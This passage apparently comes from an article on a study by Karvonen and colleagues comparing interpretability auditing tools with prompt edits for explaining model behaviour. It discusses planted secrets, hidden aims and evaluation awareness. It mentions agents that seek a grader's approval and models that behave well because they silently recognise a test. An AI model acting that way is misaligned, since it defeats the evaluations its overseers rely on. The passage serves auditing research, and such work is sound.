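Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what an auditor has to look for. A planted secret shows up as a concept that is active in the network but not mentioned in the prompt, so the auditor can search for whatever seems out of place. In the Gemma example, the cause was visible in the prompt. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The tool that translates activations into sentences explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Saliency maps have a similar weakness.

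Supporters often reply that these tools are meant to suggest theories for other methods to test. The team looked at four published cases of this and found that Claude Opus could have guessed each theory from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the reply, but four cases are too few to be conclusive.

The study's implications for hidden aims are less clear. Its examples are mostly mistakes and quirks with a cause in the prompt, whereas an agent that seeks its grader's approval may represent a grader even when the prompt mentions none. Such a representation would look more like a planted secret, and a tool that reads activations might reveal it. Neither the auditing games nor this study measured whether aims that arise over a long training run leave such a clear sign.

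When a tester can edit the prompt, few methods work better. A complete investigation by the team's automated method cost one or two dollars and needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read activations would be most useful where no clean edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Testers have also tried steering, which changes the activations, for that purpose. Karvonen and colleagues left steering out of their comparison because it comes close to running the experiment whose result the tools had to predict.
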